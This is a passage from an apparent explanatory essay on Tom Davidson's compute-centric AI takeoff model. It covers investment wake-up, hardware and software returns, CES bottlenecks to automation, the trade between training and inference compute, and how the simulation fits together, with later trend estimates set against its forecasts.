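C0 is 3.5e18 FLOP, the point at which they are equal. At 1e24 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs when the reviewer was writing, using a transformer is equivalent to having about ten times as much compute, and at 1e36 FLOP about 1,400 times as much. Assuming the advantage stayed constant from 1e24 FLOP would therefore underestimate it at 1e36 by a factor of about 150. The reviewer thought three more breakthroughs of this size might come before AGI. Together they would make the error a factor of several million, which is more than the whole gap between 20% and 100% of tasks.

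This is a strong objection to a fixed multiplier, but its numbers are very sensitive to the exponent, because they extrapolate a comparison between two designs more than 17 OOMs past the point where the designs were equal. With an exponent of 1.10 instead of 1.18, the factor of 150 would be about 16. The argument also predicts faster progress on harder tasks, which the reviewer found in most of the published measurements but not all. At the least, the objection is another reason to doubt that software progress towards AGI should be half as fast as on ImageNet.

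### What happens when investors wake up

The amount of research depends on how much investors spend, which the model sets with a simple rule. Spending grows at roughly its old pace until AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. After that, investors have "woken up" and spending grows faster. Davidson reasoned that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while annual investment in AI hardware and software was only in the tens of billions. He expected either AI revenue or impressive demonstrations to eventually draw attention to the difference. Some later models instead derive the increase in spending from the profits firms expect.

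He estimated the new growth rates from cases where an industry or research field had grown under heavy demand. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes these estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

| What grows | Rate after wake-up | Rates outside this range would surprise Davidson | Comparisons he used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual hardware research | 17% | 8–35% | US defence research, 1950–62 (15%); research at the chip designer Nvidia, 2016–21 (19%) |
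| Annual software research | 25% | 15–40% | Besiroglu's counts (20–42%) |
| World spending on compute | 22% | 10–40% | Revenue of the chipmaker TSMC; wartime munitions; time to build a chip factory |

Before wake-up, hardware research grows at about 4% a year and software research at about 20%, so the change at wake-up is much larger for hardware. Davidson thought the semiconductor field could double every three or four years because enough physicists, materials scientists and people in finance could retrain to work in it. US space research grew faster, at 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, but it started from almost nothing.

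For the 22% compute figure, Davidson assumed that buyers will take every chip the industry can make, so growth is limited by how fast factories can expand. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew by 20% to 45% a year, but governments could convert existing factories, which is not an option for the most advanced chips. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubled in that time, growth would be between 14% and 35% a year, and Davidson considered even this optimistic. He averaged the midpoints of his rough ranges for TSMC, munitions and factories to get 22%. The calculation treats dollars as a count of chips and ignores the possibility that a rush of buyers raises the price.

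### Why better chips arrive late

When spending on hardware research starts growing faster, hardware progress speeds up only gradually, because it depends on cumulative spending. Say the industry now spends 1 unit a year on research, and its budget has long grown at 5% a year. Its total spending so far is then about 20 units, and this year's unit adds 5% to the total. If the budget starts growing at 17% a year, next year's spending is only slightly larger than it would have been, and still small compared with the 20 units already spent. The total's growth rate rises to about 8% a year after five years, a little over 10% after eight and 14% after fifteen.

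With r at 5.2, FLOP per dollar therefore improves at 26% a year when investors wake up and at a little over 50% a year eight years later. If the total grew at 17%, the rate would be 88%, a doubling about every nine months, but in this example it still hasn't reached that rate after 15 years. Software is less affected by this lag because its research budget was already growing at 20%, and the model raises that only to 25%.

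Davidson felt that his hardware forecast was a little slow. Annual research budgets might more than double at once when investors take notice, before settling into steady growth. In the example, doubling this year's budget would immediately raise the growth of cumulative spending from 5% to 10%, an increase that otherwise takes most of a decade. He left the jump out partly because he was unsure that the field could use so much money well so soon.

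The same arithmetic leads the model to forecast slower hardware progress before wake-up. Growth in annual semiconductor research had slowed from about 10% to about 4%, and growth of the cumulative total was still falling towards the lower rate. The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that counting only AI chips might reverse this forecast.

### The penalty for working in parallel

The simulation also raises each year's research effort to an exponent, 0.7 by default, before adding it to the total. The exponent accounts for effort wasted when many people work at once, for example when two companies make the same discovery. Doubling the effort raises a year's contribution by 62% with an exponent of 0.7, but by only 7% with an exponent of 0.1.

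A critic who argued for longer timelines thought an exponent of 0.1 was more accurate than the playground's default of 0.7. The playground cites Besiroglu's dissertation to support its default, but according to the critic, the dissertation estimates the exponent at 0.02 to 0.13, and even the figure it quotes from other economists is only about 0.2. The critic also thought AI research was likely to be especially wasteful, because investors who don't understand the field would fund hopeless projects, and rival companies would duplicate each other's work, as would the United States and China. Changing the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the best-guess scenario.

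Kokotajlo replied that plenty of research fields have secretive companies and ignorant investors. He conceded that AI may attract more hype than anything before it, but doubted that this would change the result much. When he tried the same change, it added two years in the playground's aggressive scenario and three with his own inputs. The estimates are consistent because full automation arrives in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, so a lower exponent has little time to make a difference.

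Kokotajlo also questioned the use of the penalty when AI merely makes each researcher faster, since nobody extra is then working in parallel.

The *Takeoff speeds report* notes that past data on how fast technology improved as research grew fix only the product of r and the exponent. Anyone who lowers the exponent should therefore raise r to compensate, or the equation will no longer match the history Davidson fitted it to. Even then, a low exponent delays the response to new money. In the example above, growth in FLOP per dollar took about eight years to double when there was no penalty. Dividing that time by the exponent gives about 11 years for 0.7 and about 80 for 0.1.

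The critic is right that the exponent matters, at least for hardware. If it is 0.1, a rush of investment barely speeds up chip progress during a takeoff of normal length. The exponent matters less for software before AI contributes to the research, because wake-up changes the growth of software research little.

### Using more of the world's chips at once

Developers can also enlarge the biggest training run without waiting for new chips or ideas, by putting more of the existing chips into it. Davidson splits the dollars spent on the largest run into two parts:

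dollars on the largest run = world spending on compute × share used by the largest run

For the *Takeoff speeds report*, Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington estimated how much computing the world's chips could do. Running every stand-alone GPU for a year would give about 2e28 FLOP, and including the processors in phones and other devices would raise this to about 2e29. Davidson took 10% of these totals, or 2e27 to 2e28 FLOP, as a realistic limit for one training run, which might mean using 30% of the world's compute for four months. This limit is 3 to 4 orders of magnitude above the largest run as of July 2022.

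He expected developers to use up much of this room before wake-up. He thought that by 2030 the cost of the largest training run would rise about 400 times from the roughly $10 million Google spent on its PaLM model, while the world's stock of compute would grow about fivefold. That would leave only 1 or 2 OOMs of room.

If more room were left, takeoff could be very sudden. One company might buy most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and train a model with 100 times as much compute as any before it. If the gap between partial and full automation were 2 OOMs or less, the company could cross it in a single step. Davidson points out that the surest way to avoid this is to scale up training runs early, while AI is still weak. He doesn't recommend it, because larger runs might also draw investors' attention sooner and leave less time for safety research.

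His figures for how quickly the share will rise after wake-up are inconsistent. The summary gives "3X per year" and, in brackets, a growth rate of 72%. Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of 110%, while 72% is only about a doubling. The *Takeoff speeds report* is also inconsistent, giving 110% (an OOM every two years) in one place and about 75% (an OOM every three years) in another.

The toy calculation below uses the slower rate. Davidson puts total growth in dollars spent on the largest run at 97%, which is 75% for the share plus 22% for world spending. A footnote gives three years per OOM, and "3X per year" may be a slip for that. Either rate would be slower than in the recent past. He estimates that the share grew at about 150% between 2012 and 2018, or an OOM every 18 months. He expected engineering problems to slow this growth, because training has to work efficiently across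 ever more chips.

### Crossing the gap without help from AI

These rates are enough for a rough takeoff time if AI does none of the research. Davidson compares this to a world that uses its new AI systems only for demonstrations. At wake-up, the largest run grows for four reasons:

- 22% from world spending on compute
- 75% from the rising share
- about 26% from better chips
- 31% from better software (1.25 × 25%)

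Total growth is about 154% a year, or nearly 0.7 OOMs. Once the share reaches its limit, Davidson puts growth at about 92% a year, or 0.4 OOMs. Spending and software account for 53 percentage points of this, which leaves 39 for chips, the midpoint between 26% at wake-up and 52% eight years later.

He assumes that the share can supply 1 OOM of the 4-OOM gap. The other 3 must come from the other sources:

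3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs per year = 7.5 years, or roughly 8

The eight-year result does not depend on how fast the share rises, so the conflict between 72% and 110% does not affect it. Whether the share takes two years or three to supply its OOM, it finishes well before the other sources have supplied theirs.

The difference between the two rates matters more when the gap is small. Crossing a gap of 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) takes about 2.7 years at the slower rate and 2.5 at the faster one, while crossing 1 OOM takes 1.4 years or 1.1. Halving the gap from 4 OOMs to 2 cuts the time by more than half, about two thirds, because the rising share still supplies a full OOM.

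### What has happened since

Three of these inputs can be compared with estimates that Epoch AI had made by early 2025 of how fast they were really growing.

| Input | Davidson's expectation before wake-up | Estimated trend by early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | doubles every 2.5 years | triples every year |
| FLOP per dollar | doubles about every 3 years | rises 35–60% a year, doubling every 1.5 to 2.3 years |
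| Dollars spent on the largest run | roughly doubles every year (400-fold by 2030) | multiplies by 2.5 every year |

Spending was close to what Davidson expected. Chips improved somewhat faster than he assumed, and software improved much faster, tripling every year. That is a continuous growth rate of 110%, about four times the rate he assumed for the years before wake-up and more than three times the rate he assumed for the years after it.

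The growth rate of software is r multiplied by the growth rate of cumulative research, which may also have risen, so faster software progress does not by itself show that r is four times too low. If cumulative research grew 20% a year, tripling would imply an r of 5.5, just above the range Davidson allowed. If it grew 42% a year, r would be about 2.6, close to Kokotajlo's figure. Either way, Davidson's halving of software progress has proved a poor forecast of how fast algorithms would improve.

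Training runs have grown accordingly. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. That is over 30 times the largest run Davidson knew of in July 2022, which means physical FLOP alone grew nearly fourfold a year. Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute across the ten largest models to using more chips, and 48% across the five largest.

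Investment also seems to have surged before the model's trigger for wake-up, which is AI that can automate 6% of tasks. The cost of the largest training run grew 2.5-fold a year, a continuously compounded rate of 92%, which is close to the 97% Davidson expected after wake-up. By one rough estimate, the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research (possibly as little as 1% or as much as 10%). Davidson thought AI research would be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so the share of all tasks was probably lower and well short of 6%. Training one model cost about $10 million in 2022, while training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024.

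Davidson had expected the cost of training to climb steeply before wake-up, so the surge doesn't contradict his forecast for the largest run. But it does make a single trigger at 6% look too simple, because investors in training runs evidently responded to what they thought AI would become. Researchers and chip factories may take longer to follow. With an early surge, AI reaches 20% of tasks sooner, but developers then have less room left for larger training runs, so more of the remaining progress has to come from new chips and better algorithms.

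## How partial automation speeds up research and output

The eight-year estimate for crossing the gap assumes that AI does no useful work along the way. Davidson expects it to do a great deal, because AI that can handle a third or half of the tasks in chip design or algorithm research should already speed up that work. To estimate by how much, he adapted a model economists use to study automation.

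The model treats an economy, or a field of research, as a collection of tasks that all contribute to one result. At first, people do nearly all of them. As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks and people move to the ones that remain, which happens immediately in the simulation.

### Why the scarcest task matters

Suppose a research team plans experiments, writes code and interprets results, and AI keeps making the coding faster. The team gets more done, but planning and interpretation soon limit its progress, and further speedups in coding add almost nothing. This happens later if the team can use plentiful code to make up for scarce planning, for example by trying every option instead of choosing carefully.

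Economists often describe this with a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = (w₁X₁^ρ + w₂X₂^ρ + … + wₙXₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output. Each X is the amount of work done on one task, with 1 as the starting level, and each w is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. At ρ = 1, it makes up for the shortage completely. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes one that multiplies the tasks together, known as Cobb-Douglas, in which more work on any task always helps. When ρ is negative, the neglected tasks limit output, however much work goes into the others.

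Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. At that value, if two tasks have equal weight and the work on one of them increases a hundredfold, output rises to (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1)^(−2), or about 3.3 times its old level. Even infinite work on that task would raise output to only 4 times its old level.

The economists Jones and Tonetti use the same type of function and compare the scarce tasks to the weakest links in a chain. In their version, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task.

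According to Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation has three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, so the same reasoning about bottlenecks applies to GDP and to both kinds of research.

### The boost from automating part of the work

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks. The people who used to do them now work on the remaining share, 1 − x, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human work as before. AI must at least keep up with this on its own tasks, or people would go back to them. Work on every task then rises by the same factor, and so does output:

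minimum boost = 1/(1 − x)

AI can also do far more of its tasks than people ever did. If it does an unlimited amount, its terms in the CES formula vanish, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. Only the human tasks remain:

maximum boost = ((1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the exponent 1 − 1/ρ is 3, so the maximum boost is the cube of the minimum. The middle column below shows the boost if AI does ten times as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs.

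| Share of tasks automated | Minimum boost | AI does 10 times as much per task | Maximum boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 17 | 64 |

The maximum is very sensitive to ρ. With half the tasks automated, it is 4 if ρ is −1 and 32 if ρ is −0.25. Davidson calls his evidence on the strength of these bottlenecks "weakly-relevant" and ranks their strength in research as the sixth most important input for takeoff speed.

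He expects research to get closer to the maximum than to the minimum, because developers will run so many copies. After investors wake up, the share of the world's compute that runs AI on software research climbs quickly to a cap, which is about 20% in the summary and about 10% in the *Takeoff speeds report*. The simulation also treats an AGI as about 60 times as productive as a human researcher. This combines a factor of 3 for working without sleep or leisure, a factor of 2 for better motivation, and a factor of 10 for thinking perhaps 1,000 times faster. One mind working 1,000 times faster gets more done than 1,000 people working in parallel, because it avoids the duplicated work that the parallelisation penalty represents. With an exponent of two thirds, the advantage is 1,000^(1/3), or 10.

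The formula also implies that very limited automation adds little to research output. If the AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, as the rough estimate mentioned earlier suggests, they raised output by 3% to 8%. If they could automate 10%, the top of the estimate's range, they would have raised it by 11% to 37%.

The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that automation's effect on growth depends on its speed, in response to the objection that machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1700 without causing explosive growth. Automating 90% of tasks raises output per person at least tenfold. A tenfold rise is growth of less than 1% a year over 300 years, but about 26% a year over ten years. Past automation also left people with essential work to do, whereas many growth models predict accelerating growth if machines can do everything. The arithmetic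 is sound, but it means that the formula cannot predict explosive growth without an estimate of how quickly AI will move from one task to the next.

### When AI outweighs the extra researchers

In research, the boost applies to the work done each year and multiplies the effect of hiring. If spending doubles human effort and AI doubles what that effort achieves, the field does four times as much research. But the extra research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so progress speeds up after a one-off boost and later slows down, and it keeps accelerating only if the boost keeps growing.

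Two feedback loops increase the speedup from partial automation. Better software raises the effective compute of the largest training run, which lets AI take over more tasks. It also makes each copy cheaper to run, so developers can put more copies on the tasks AI already does. Better chips have the same two effects but take longer, because factories must first manufacture them, while new software can run immediately on existing chips.

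The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates when these loops start to matter using the Cobb-Douglas version of the model, which is easier to solve because it has no ceiling. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in software research, the research done each year is:

I = L^(1 − f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers and C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. In growth rates, this becomes:

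g(I) = (1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(C)

Effective compute grows at roughly 100% a year, so AI adds about f × 100% to the growth of research. Davidson expects human investment in software research to grow at 25% a year after wake-up, and AI's contribution passes this when f reaches 25%. The threshold for hardware research is about the same. Human investment there grows more slowly, at 17% a year, but equipment accounts for 30% of the work, so AI has less to speed up.

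AI has a weaker effect on chip spending, which it raises by raising GDP, because physical capital accounts for half of GDP. In the simulation, if GDP growth rises from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster. AI's contribution overtakes the 22% growth in world spending on compute only once AI does about 45% of tasks. Davidson considers it conservative to assume that spending speeds up only as much as GDP, since firms would probably direct more of AI's help to chip factories than to the average business.

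Bottlenecks raise these thresholds. For software research, the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that about 35% may be more realistic than 25%. Either way, most of the acceleration in the first part of takeoff comes from people spending more money, and AI becomes the main cause somewhere in the middle.

### Work that thinking cannot replace

Unlike the formula described so far, the simulation never lets AI take over everything. It reserves some tasks for physical capital, such as buildings, machines and laboratory equipment, and neither people nor AI can do those tasks.

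This limits what even an unlimited supply of AGIs could achieve. With no additional capital, Davidson guesses that GDP would rise about 6 times and the rate of hardware research about 100 times. Part 1 of the *Takeoff speeds report* instead gives about 4 times for GDP. The difference may come from the choice of ρ. If capital does a share α of the work and thinking becomes unlimited, the CES formula gives:

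maximum boost = α^(1/ρ)

With α at one half and ρ at −0.5, this is exactly 4. A limit of 6 requires a ρ of about −0.39.

The limit for hardware research is much higher, partly because capital has a smaller share. Davidson set that share at 30%, based on data for research in general, which put labour's share between 65% and 90%. With a share of 30% and a ρ of −0.5, unlimited thinking would speed up hardware research only about 11 times. A 100-fold limit requires a ρ of about −0.26, which means that thought can replace equipment much more easily in a chip laboratory than in the economy at large. Davidson chose these values because it seemed to him that billions of copies of the smartest people, running at 100 times human speed, could accelerate research enormously. The 100-fold limit is therefore only as reliable as this thought experiment.

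The model has no separate category for physical labour, so anyone who expects a lack of robots to hold AI back has to represent this by giving capital a larger share.

When AI first raises GDP, people reinvest some of the gain in machines and buildings, so the stock of capital grows faster. Once cognitive work is so plentiful that more of it hardly affects GDP, capital growth levels off. It speeds up again only through general technological progress, which the simulation leaves at its old pace. The *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that this second speed-up takes unrealistically long. Davidson expects that billions of AGIs would need much less time to design automated factories that can build copies of themselves within a year.

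### Experiments as a bottleneck in software

Software research needs little equipment except a lot of computers, because researchers often cannot tell whether a new algorithm works until they train a model with it. In the simulation, computing power for experiments therefore takes the place of capital, and a fixed share of the work depends on it. This computing power is measured in physical FLOP, so better algorithms don't relieve the shortage.

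The *Takeoff speeds report* also argues, more optimistically, that a shortage of compute for experiments may not hold back progress in algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, an experiment on a system of the same ability needs half as much compute. So if each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many experiments as the last, the total compute needed per doubling stays the same. Experiments hold back this kind of progress only if each doubling takes more than twice as many as the last. Researchers could also rely less on large experiments by testing ideas on small models, stopping unpromising runs early or reasoning more from theory.

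The argument is weaker for research that makes AI more capable, because more capable systems may take more compute to train and test. This matters most for what Davidson calls a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating rate without new chips. After considering experiments, he lowered his probability of such a singularity from about 85% to 70%. He also cut his estimate of how much software would improve before the acceleration ended, from about 5 orders of magnitude to 2 or 3.

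Evidence on how well researchers can substitute for compute is scarce. Until recently, the main estimate came from manufacturing plants, which may have little in common with AI laboratories. A later analysis used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. Firms should have responded by greatly increasing their compute per employee if compute can easily replace researchers, and by increasing it less if the two only work well together.

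The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The scarcer input holds research back if σ is below 1, as when a ρ of −0.5 gives a σ of 0.67.

When the analysis measured compute in FLOP, σ was about 2.6, so compute should hardly be a bottleneck. But frontier models have grown, so testing an idea at full size takes more compute than it used to. When the analysis counted how many experiments of nearly frontier size a firm could afford, σ was about −0.1. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the margin of error includes zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

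The second version addresses the better question, but its result is less informative than it looks. Firms rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so the analysis assumed that every firm always used the same multiple of its training compute, based on one reported figure for OpenAI. This keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant regardless of prices, so an elasticity near zero is almost built in. The salary and staff data also involved guesswork, and neither version accounts for the possibility that faster or more capable AI researchers might choose their experiments better than people do.

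These estimates leave open whether Davidson's bottleneck is too weak or too strong, but they show that the answer depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones.

### Why AI research may be automated early

In the simulation, AI's training requirements are slightly lower for tasks in hardware and software research than for tasks in the rest of the economy. By the time AI can automate 20% of all tasks, it might already have automated 40% of research tasks. This would boost research by a factor of 1.7 to 4.6 as takeoff begins, compared with 1.25 to 1.95 if AI could do only 20% of research tasks.

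*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* gives several reasons to expect this head start. AI research involves a lot of coding, and a computer can often check automatically whether code works, which supplies almost unlimited training data. Benchmarks make progress fairly easy to measure. The work is nearly all cognitive, so automating it doesn't require robots, and no industry has better skills or stronger incentives for fitting AI into its own workflow. Davidson adds that internal research tools face fewer regulations than products and don't depend on customers who may distrust AI.

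However, the reviewer notes that AI research takes deep understanding and creativity, which may be among the last things AI masters. If AI did the coding but people still chose what to investigate, the human work would be the kind of bottleneck that the CES formula describes. The case for a head start is therefore strongest for the early part of the work. The head start would matter much less if the hardest research tasks needed as much training as the hardest tasks elsewhere.

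In the runs with varied inputs, Davidson allows that research may be much easier to automate than other work. This shortens the median takeoff from about four years to three, because with a larger head start in automating research, research is already moving faster when takeoff begins.

### How much AI shortens takeoff

To measure the effect of automation as a whole, Davidson reran five scenarios without AI's contribution. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these takeoff times in years, from 20% to 100% of tasks in the general economy:

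| Scenario | With AI's help | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium timelines | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium timelines, inputs that favour a fast takeoff | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium timelines, inputs that favour a slow takeoff | 27.0 | 46.5 |

AI's help makes takeoff between 1.7 and 4.5 times faster. Davidson's overall figure is about 2.5. The average in this table is closer to 3, but the effect is smaller when he measures takeoff by research tasks. The average of both sets is about 2.6.

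A toy calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that without AI's help, each further percentage point of tasks takes the same time to automate, and that AI speeds up progress by the minimum boost, 1/(1 − x). Going from 20% to 100% of tasks then takes 40% of the original time, which is 2.5 times faster. Most of the time saved comes late. The step from 20% to 30% takes 75% as long as it would without AI, and the step from 80% to 90% takes only 15% as long. The match is partly luck, because the full simulation has larger boosts, diminishing returns and factories that take time to produce chips. But the toy calculation explains why the overall speedup is so much smaller than the very large boosts near the end.

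### Giving AI more time to think

AI can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when it works on a problem, for instance by writing many answers, evaluating them and submitting the best. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model 30 times larger takes about 900 times as much compute to train, so using 100 times as much compute to run the model replaced nearly 3 OOMs of training compute.

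The *Takeoff speeds report* also cites a 2021 experiment by Andy Jones with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on the board game Hex. With a tenth of the training compute, the program could reach the same level of play by using 15 times as much compute while playing.

This trade could matter a lot, because anyone able to train AGI would have an enormous amount of compute for running it. Davidson assumes that an AGI takes 1e36 FLOP to train and 1e16 FLOP per second to run. A four-month training run (about 10 million seconds) would need 1e29 FLOP per second. Once it ended, the same computers could run 10 trillion (1e13) AGIs. By comparison, only tens of thousands of people work on the algorithms of the most advanced AI.

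Developers could use some of this surplus to get more out of a weaker model. In one of his examples, the largest training run is 1e34 FLOP, 100 times too small for AGI, but there is enough compute to run 100 billion AGIs if they existed. If the weaker model needs 100 times as much running compute to do equally good work, developers get the output of a billion AGIs, which is still far more than research needs. This could fully automate software research well before the rest of the economy, because software research has so few workers to replace.

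Davidson thinks the trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and possibly more. Including it in the simulation brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

The draft that the reviewer read had this trade turned off. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that the results are very sensitive to the trade and that developers will almost certainly make it in practice, so the model should include it with reasonable settings. Davidson had hesitated because the experiments supported a trade of only a few orders of magnitude, while a theoretical argument seemed to allow it indefinitely. The reviewer saw no conflict and supplied a theoretical model in which the trade stops after about three orders of magnitude. The published summary lists the trade as one reason its AGI forecasts are earlier than those of Bio Anchors, and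 it ranks the limit on the trade as the seventh most important input for takeoff speed.

Later work supports a limited trade between training compute and inference compute, which is used to run a trained model. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports a rule of thumb from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of compute. Some techniques make the opposite trade from Davidson's. For example, developers can train a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, which takes more compute in training but less each time the model is used. A company with millions of users has good reason to do this, so the largest surplus of inference compute will not always go into longer thinking.

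Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer, have since made longer thinking a standard way to improve AI. Epoch AI built this into GATE, a later model of AI and the economy in which training compute and running compute together determine which tasks AI can automate and at what cost. *Announcing GATE* gives reasoning models as the example. The reviewer was therefore right that the trade between training and running compute belonged in the 2023 model.

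It is less clear whether reasoning models also confirm Davidson's range of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. Extra attempts help most when someone can recognise the right answer, as with a proof or a program that must pass tests. They help less with a business plan whose quality may take a year to judge, and full automation includes both kinds of work.

The reviewer had also suggested that step-by-step reasoning might be a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency would miss. If so, part of the improvement comes from better methods of thinking, and the simulation would be wrong to treat all of it as a trade between training compute and running compute. A developer with such a method could automate more tasks without a larger training run, and the extra running compute would not reliably predict how many.

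## How the parts run together in one simulation

In the Full Takeoff Model, the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the work AI does helps determine how large the next run will be. The program therefore advances in small time steps and recalculates everything at each step. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the results of the three production functions determine the capital, compute and automation available in the next step.

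### One step of the simulation

A step begins with the world's stock of computing power. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the rule in yearly form:

compute next year = compute this year + (world output × share of output spent on compute × FLOP per dollar)

"Compute" here means the number of FLOP that the world's chips could perform if they all ran for a year. The largest training run uses a share of this, and multiplying by software converts it into effective compute:

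largest run = world compute × share used by the largest run × software

The simulation then looks up which tasks AI can perform. With the best-guess inputs, a run of 1e32 effective FLOP is enough for AI to perform 20% of the tasks in the general economy and a somewhat larger share of the tasks in research.

AI takes over a task only if there is also enough compute to replace everyone who does it. Harder tasks need more runtime compute as well as more training compute. Matching one worker takes 1e15 FLOP per second at the 20% level and 1e17 for AGI, although Davidson's summary uses 1e16 for AGI. This range is narrower than the one for training because training compute rises faster with model size and also depends on the training horizon.

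Each AGI counts for about 60 people in research and 6 in producing goods and services. The lower figure excludes the benefit of faster thinking, which Davidson doubted would help much outside research. The number of people AI has to replace can also rise as it automates more work. For example, if AI takes over email and office workers spend the free time coding, more AI is needed to replace them at coding.

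This check rarely delays automation when AGI needs a very large training run. Suppose a run of 1e32 FLOP lasts four months, or about 10 million seconds. Afterwards, the same computers can supply 1e25 FLOP per second, enough for 10 billion AI workers at the 20% level, which is more than the world's population. But if AGI took 1e28 FLOP to train, the computers used to train it could run only about 10,000 AGIs.

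Compute for running AI is usually so plentiful that some very rough head counts have little effect on the results. The simulation starts with 1.6 million people in AI software research in 2022, which the *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges is 10 to 100 times too many. The figure is the world's population multiplied by the field's share of world output, which overestimates the number of researchers because they earn far more than the average person.

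The simulation next divides people, capital and compute among three activities: producing goods and services, hardware research and software research. After wake-up, research gets a growing share and production gets the rest. Within each activity, the simulation spreads people evenly over the tasks that AI has not taken over. The three production functions then give world output and the amount of each kind of research done during the step.

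These results update everything else:

- New research adds to the cumulative totals, and so raises FLOP per dollar and software. Each tenfold improvement lowers the returns, r, by a fixed amount, until r reaches zero at the physical limit. If r is 2 and the limit is six orders of magnitude (OOMs) away, r falls to 1 after three of them.
- People reinvest part of world output in machines and buildings.
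- Another part of world output pays for chips. After wake-up this share grows at 19% a year, which together with ordinary GDP growth of 3% produces the 22% growth in world spending on compute.
- The largest training run takes a growing share of the world's compute, until it reaches a cap.

The labour force and total factor productivity follow paths that nothing in the simulation can change. The labour force grows with population. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. These two inputs make GDP grow at about 3% a year even without AI.

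AI in the model can therefore make goods and design better chips, but it cannot speed up research in medicine or farming. Davidson acknowledges that this omission makes takeoff a little too slow, but he expects the effect to be small at first. Doubling general research only doubles the rate at which technology improves, and the benefits take years to build up, whereas doubling the work that goes into goods and services doubles output immediately.

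### Delays and spending limits

Better chips take effect slowly, because each year's production only adds to the stock of older ones. Suppose the world has 2 units of compute and makes 1 unit a year. If a new chip design doubles yearly production to 2 units, the stock a year later is 4 units instead of 3, which is only a third more.

Users can add a further delay between designing a chip and starting to make it, since a new design may need new equipment or even a new factory. The simulation does not separate chips suited to AI from other chips, which Davidson points out as a weakness.

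Several caps limit how far spending can grow. The *Takeoff speeds report* caps spending on compute at 10% of world output. People receive roughly 60% of GDP in wages, and the report supposes that the world might pay a comparable share to rent chips once AI does the work of human brains. It lowers this share to 10% because running AI has other costs and cheap thinking may be worth less when other inputs are scarce. The largest training run can use at most a tenth of the world's compute, so its cost cannot exceed about 1% of world output.

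The cap on hardware research is 3% of world output in the report and 1% in the summary. Today's budget of about $80 billion is less than 0.1%, so even the lower cap leaves room for well over a decade of growth at 17% a year. Spending on compute would take about 15 years to reach its cap of 10% of world output, even if all of the chip industry's $550 billion in revenue counted toward it. In most runs AGI arrives before spending reaches either cap, so their exact levels matter little unless AGI is very hard to train.

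### Which feedback loop matters more

AI's work enlarges the next training run through two feedback loops. In the research loop, AI improves chips and algorithms, and in the GDP loop, it raises the economic output that pays for chips.

The simpler formulas in the *Takeoff speeds report*, which leave out bottlenecks, allow a rough comparison. Suppose AI does 30% of the cognitive tasks in every activity and effective compute grows at 100% a year.

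| Activity | Growth that AI adds, in points a year | Progress per point of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 30 | 1.25 points of software |
| Hardware research | 21 | 5.2 points of FLOP per dollar |
| Goods and services (GDP) | 15 | 1 point of spending on compute |

AI adds less where production depends more on equipment and other capital. Multiplying across the table gives about 38 points of extra software growth and 15 points of extra spending. The same multiplication gives 109 points for chips, but most of that comes years later because cumulative research and the stock of chips both respond slowly. The research loop is therefore stronger before AGI, and its software half takes effect first.

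Part of this result comes from the conservative assumption that AI helps chip factories no more than it helps the average business, which weakens the loop through GDP. But in the simulation, the whole economy adopts AI without delay. Shops and hospitals would probably take longer to adopt it than AI laboratories, so the simulated rise in GDP probably comes too early.

### The best-guess run

With Davidson's best guess for every input, AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks in 2044, about five years after it can automate 20%.

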